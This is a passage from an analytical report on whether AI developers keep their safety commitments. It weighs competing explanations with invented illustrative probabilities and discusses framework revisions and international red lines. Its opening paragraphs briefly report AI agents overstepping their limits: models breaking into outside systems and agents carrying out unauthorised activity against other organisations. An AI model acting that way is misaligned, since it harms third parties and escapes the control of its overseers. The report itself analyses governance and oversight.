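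Public pressure was strong and grew through the autumn. In August American lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article carried by Rep. Lieu's office. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development ‘Limits’* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, citing the Hugging Face attack and alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing models without the necessary safeguards. OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so many others could also have complained.

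Anthropic denied that an incident had caused its November delay, but it also faced criticism. On the day it listed its shares, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, calling for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety, spoke at the protest. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months. Because the company recruits people on its reputation for caution, it could lose staff if the criticism spread.

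Google's conduct is the clearest sign that attention had an effect of its own. The company knew that its models had broken into three outside systems in May, but it told the public only after a newspaper asked. This is evidence about Google's openness rather than its restraint, and the company may have privately tightened its tests before the newspaper asked.

If the companies acted because of the danger itself, they should keep the new monitoring and isolation after the newspapers lose interest, since the models will be no less capable. If they acted because of the scrutiny, they should weaken the expensive parts first, and the monitoring that outsiders can't see would be the easiest to cut. As of early December 2026, nobody could tell which explanation was right, because the scrutiny had not let up.

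## Weighing the broken and the kept promises together

Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, and in April it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. Some cases are much more informative than others, so one case on each side does not necessarily mean a draw. California now requires safety reports, for example, so a developer that fears only a fine will publish them on time as readily as one that fears a catastrophe. An expensive delay to a model's release might help tell the two apart in a way that even fifty punctual reports would not.

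### Comparing how well each explanation predicts an event

Readers can weigh each event by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the event would be under one explanation than under another. Suppose a developer would drop a certain limit six times in ten if one explanation were true, and one time in ten if another were. The ratio is 6, so seeing the developer drop the limit should multiply the odds of the first explanation against the second by six. If the ratio is close to 1, the odds should hardly change.

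The example below compares three explanations:

- A: limits hold whatever rivals do.
- B: limits hold only while rivals keep theirs, or once the danger is visible.
- C: limits hold only under outside pressure, such as laws, lawsuits or bad publicity.

A is the unconditional version of the claim, and B combines the versions that depend on rivals and on evidence. Under C, fear of catastrophe does not by itself make developers keep their safety commitments.

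All the figures in the table are invented. Each explanation starts with a probability of one third, and the next two columns give the probability of each event if that explanation is true.

| Explanation | Start | Developer drops its pause commitment | Developer holds back a release before any accident | Result | Result if C's 0.2 becomes 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 15% | 11% |
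| B | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 56% | 43% |
| C | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 30% | 46% |

The first set of results comes from multiplying the two probabilities in each row, which gives 0.08 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.16 for C. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.54, gives the percentages, which total 101% because of rounding. The starting values do not affect these results because they are equal.

Based on the dropped commitment alone, C is most likely at 53%, followed by B at 40% and A at 7%. The delayed release more than doubles the probability of A and lowers that of C, because a developer that acts only under pressure has little reason to hold back a product when nothing has gone wrong. B ends up most likely because neither event would be very surprising if B were true.

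#### Which figures matter most

If a developer of type C would hold back a release 40% of the time instead of 20%, C becomes more probable than B, at 46% to 43%. The two are equally probable when that rate is 37.5%. Which type is more probable therefore depends on whether the developer would have held back if nobody had been watching.

A figure above 20% is easy to defend for Mythos, because a developer that responded only to outside opinion might have restricted the release for the publicity. OpenAI's pause of staff access to a model trained for long tasks is a better example of restraint when no outsiders were watching, but the company gave up so little that any of the three types of developer might have done the same.

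Readers could also question the 10% chance that a type A developer drops its commitment. Of the four possible causes of a change, learning is the most compatible with type A. Someone who thinks Anthropic mainly learned that its promise was badly designed might raise that chance to 30%. The probability of type A would then end at 34%, about where it started, with B at 43% and C at 23%. However, the evidence that competition best explains the dropped pause is a reason to keep the estimated chance of a type A developer dropping its commitment low.

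The result also depends on the starting probabilities. Someone who was 80% sure of A, and gave B and C 10% each, would still put A at 58% after both events. On these figures, the two events together favour B over A by less than four to one, which is not enough to overturn a firm belief.

People can also choose probabilities to fit what they already know happened, so predictions made in advance are more useful. Mowshowitz describes a dispute over the old Responsible Scaling Policy in which Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, predicted a substantial chance that the company's commitments would eventually force it to pause. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 it stood at about 0%. Hubinger's prediction supports a low figure for A in the first column, because someone who took the limits seriously thought they could well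 cause a pause.

That April, Mowshowitz promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period in a way that was "importantly costly". Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, announced in November, only partly tests his prediction, because he did not say how long or how costly the pause would have to be.

### Faults in the sample

The calculation treats the two events as a fair and independent sample of how developers behave. The real cases depart from this assumption in several ways, which do not all bias the result toward the same explanation.

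#### Few companies

In five of the cases examined earlier, three involving Anthropic and two involving OpenAI, the developer chose restraint before any accident had happened. The evidence on changes to safety frameworks is broader but still uneven. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve developers' frameworks and compared successive versions commitment by commitment. Only seven of the developers had published more than one version, and two rewrites of Anthropic's policy account for about a third of the significant changes.

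Zhu found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them out of the binding text. The share stays between 67% and 78% no matter which company is left out, so loosening is not limited to Anthropic or OpenAI. But the 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments. If each of those counts as a tightening, tightenings outnumber loosenings by about 250 to 230. Without Meta's 2026 rewrite, which added 57 commitments, loosenings lead by about 220 to 180. The overall total deserves little weight because one document can reverse it.

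The small number of companies makes any conclusion about developers in general less certain, though not equally for kept and broken promises. Anthropic has built its reputation on caution, so its restraint may be weak evidence of how a less cautious rival would behave. The promise it dropped may be better evidence, because such a rival would probably have dropped a similar one at least as readily.

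#### Events that influence one another

Multiplying probabilities is valid only if one event does not help to cause the other. Williams and Freund note that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so a change there can spread. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found a more direct link: several companies measure the risk from their models relative to competitors' models. They warn that this could let standards weaken collectively.

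Counting linked events separately makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If four developers each loosened a similar promise for their own reasons, the invented figures above would favour C over B by about 3.2 to 1. If three of them were following the first, the four changes would count as one and favour C by only 1.3 to 1. Developers can also follow each other in showing restraint. Altman promised access for outside evaluators on the same day as Anthropic, so the two promises are not separate evidence of what each company would have done alone.

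#### Breaches that are easier to see than compliance

Outsiders notice when a system card is missing, but they rarely hear about a model that a developer kept back for another week because a test result looked wrong. A company might face ten difficult decisions, keep its limit in eight and break it in two. If outsiders learn of both breaches but only two of the eight decisions to comply, they will conclude that the company breaks its limits half the time.

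This makes developers' conduct look worse than it is, but undisclosed changes to the wording of their promises make it look better. Zhu checked whether someone who read only a company's own account of a revision could tell that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. For 64% of significant changes, the reader could not. The figure falls to 30% if mentioning the general subject counts as disclosure. By the stricter test, companies failed to disclose 70% of weakenings but only 52% of strengthenings. One undisclosed weakening was OpenAI's decision to make outside evaluation discretionary.

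Anyone who relies on announcements will therefore underestimate how much companies have loosened their promises. Zhu does not accuse the companies of concealment, since the people who write change logs may just be proud of the new measures. His figures are approximate because language models did much of the classification, nobody but Zhu reviewed it independently, and the models often disagreed about whether a company had fully disclosed a change. Still, the difference between weakenings and strengthenings appeared in seven of the eight revisions for which he could test it.

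#### Restraint that companies advertise

The cases of restraint that outsiders hear about are the ones that self-promotion could most easily explain. Karpf points out that Amodei called for a slowdown in September while Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares. If every company slowed down together, Anthropic would keep its lead.

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that the November essay announcing Anthropic's delay was Amodei's first major piece since that sale, which raised $81.3 billion. The timing does not show that he was insincere. A worried chief executive and a calculating one could both have published that essay, so it hardly favours A over C. The delay itself is better evidence, because a company would have to give something up to carry it out.

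#### Thresholds rewritten before any model reached them

Few developers have openly released a model that exceeded their own limit. xAI did so with Grok Code Fast 1, but more often developers changed the rule first or read it narrowly. Counting only outright breaches therefore makes developers look more reliable than they are. It is fairer to count rewriting a limit that was about to apply as a failure to keep it, unless the developer replaced it with something equally protective.

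Rewriting a commitment can also make later breaches impossible to detect. Zhu found 69 significant changes to the conditions that trigger a safeguard, and says that developers repeatedly removed numbers that outsiders could have checked. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds for AI research once referred to progress substantially faster than the 2020 to 2024 rate, with double that rate as an example. The later version refers only to "historical rates", although Google DeepMind's announcement said that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

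Together, the faults probably favour the developers. Only one, the visibility of breaches, clearly makes them look worse, and it affects reports of their conduct more than comparisons of their texts, which are available in full. Correcting for the faults would therefore lower A somewhat. It would do less to show whether B or C is right, because outsiders rarely see the kind of restraint that would best distinguish them.

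### From company frameworks to international red lines

The history of these frameworks is also part of a debate about international rules. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* defines a red line as a prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The campaign began at the United Nations in September 2025 and asked governments to agree on such prohibitions by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer.

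The campaign wants red lines to "build upon and enforce" the companies' voluntary commitments. One example it gives of a red line already in operation is OpenAI's promise to halt development at the critical level for cyberattacks. If company frameworks are early red lines, their history might help predict how international ones would fare. A pessimist could argue that developers did not keep limits they had written themselves, so they will not keep limits that governments agree on either.

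#### Why a common limit might hold better

The frameworks were a poor test of how well precise limits would work, because their commitments were often so vague that nobody could predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

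Others had made similar criticisms. An early critique, *responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*, held that the policies' core principles were mistaken and proposed renaming them "Voluntary Safety Commitments". Wang and colleagues, who scored companies on their White House promises, recommended that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also wanted companies to report what they had done, so that outsiders could tell whether the promises had changed anything.

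Developers also judged their own compliance, whereas an international agreement could have someone else judge it. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, welcomed the Seoul commitments in 2024 but wanted more than self-assessment. Computer Weekly reported that Bengio thought the commitments would have to be backed by regulation, and that Barnes called international agreement on red lines "vital".

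The most important difference is that no company's framework bound its rivals. If B is right, a developer drops a limit because its rivals may go ahead without that limit, and a limit that covers all of them removes that reason. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of the race between developers, also distinguishes a voluntary pledge from a common rule. In the model, a voluntary pledge to go more slowly would not hold. Making safety research more productive would help, but developers would respond to the lower risk by racing faster, which would undo 26% to 34% of the gain. These results depend on assumptions about what developers want, so they support the argument without confirming it, but they suggest that the failure of a voluntary pledge is weak evidence about whether a common rule would hold.

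#### Why the pessimist may still be right

International red lines would cover many of the same dangers as the companies' own frameworks. METR lists twelve published frameworks that set thresholds for dangerous abilities, and most of them cover biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks. According to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, both dangers came up at all its workshops, along with loss of control, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. An international inspector would therefore face some of the measurement problems that the companies could not solve. An outsider with Anthropic's inconclusive results for Claude Opus 4.6 would have been no better able than Anthropic to judge whether the model had crossed the research threshold.

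An international limit would not necessarily be more precise either. One of the campaign's examples would prohibit deploying AI systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction". It does not specify how much help would count, so it would not settle a case like Claude Opus 4, whose test results were mixed. Anthropic's threshold at least specified what kind of person the model would have to help. The campaign says its examples are only illustrations and that experts and diplomats should settle the definitions, so it may still produce a more precise limit.

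Companies also left their commitments vague partly by choice. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company could score 54%, three times the median, by copying the best practice of its peers on every criterion, but no company did. Governments may be just as unwilling to bind themselves, and would be negotiating with some of the same companies.

Developers also chose their own limits, presumably expecting to keep them. The pessimist's best argument is that if they could not, they may find it harder to keep limits that others choose for them. But the developers were guessing at how much the limits would burden them, and Habryka, quoted by Mowshowitz, calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" given what Anthropic was trying to do. A company that misjudged the burden of one limit may still be able to keep a better-designed one, especially if its competitors have to bear the same burden.

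#### Whether governments would hold the line

Countries, like companies, are tempted to go ahead alone rather than commit to shared limits. At a summit on military AI in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a non-binding declaration on responsible use. The United States and China did not sign, although the United States had endorsed a more modest document at earlier summits. In *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use*, a Reuters report carried by Asia Financial, the Dutch defence minister calls the problem a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves more than their adversaries do.

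Support for stronger rules has since grown. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. But a government can call for a rule without having to obey it, so the call is weak evidence of whether governments would comply.

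Some proposals do not rely on goodwill. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of meetings between leading AI scientists, recommends that governments register models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or ability. It would also make a country's access to global markets depend on whether its rules met a common standard. A country that stayed out would lose trade, which is the kind of incentive to join that Barrett thought a climate treaty needs.

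Governments can stop a model when they have the legal power and want to use it. In April 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argued that no institution could compel a frontier laboratory to delay or withdraw a model. Two months later, a US export order led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 for every customer. This shows that physical control is not the main obstacle to stopping a released model, at least when the developer keeps the weights on its own servers.

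How far the companies' history applies to a red line depends on how that red line works and which explanation is right:

| Explanation | A public promise without checks | A common limit that outsiders can check | A common limit with checks and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| B | Fails when developers doubt one another, unless the danger is already visible | Holds while every capable developer takes part | Holds more securely, because leaving or cheating costs more |
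| C | Holds only while the public is watching | Holds if exposure would hurt the company | Holds if the penalties are large enough |

The companies' history is mostly evidence about the first column, so it is a fair warning about the Paris declaration of 9 November 2026, which nine heads of state or government and nine companies signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promise to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models, "building on existing frameworks", and to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. If they do, outsiders will be able to compare companies more easily. Developers also promise to have ways of shutting down their models, including during training. But the declaration sets no shared threshold and no penalty, and it promises support for independent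 evaluation only "as appropriate". Google, Meta, xAI, the United States and China did not sign it, so even if B is right, the developers that signed still have to worry about rivals that did not.
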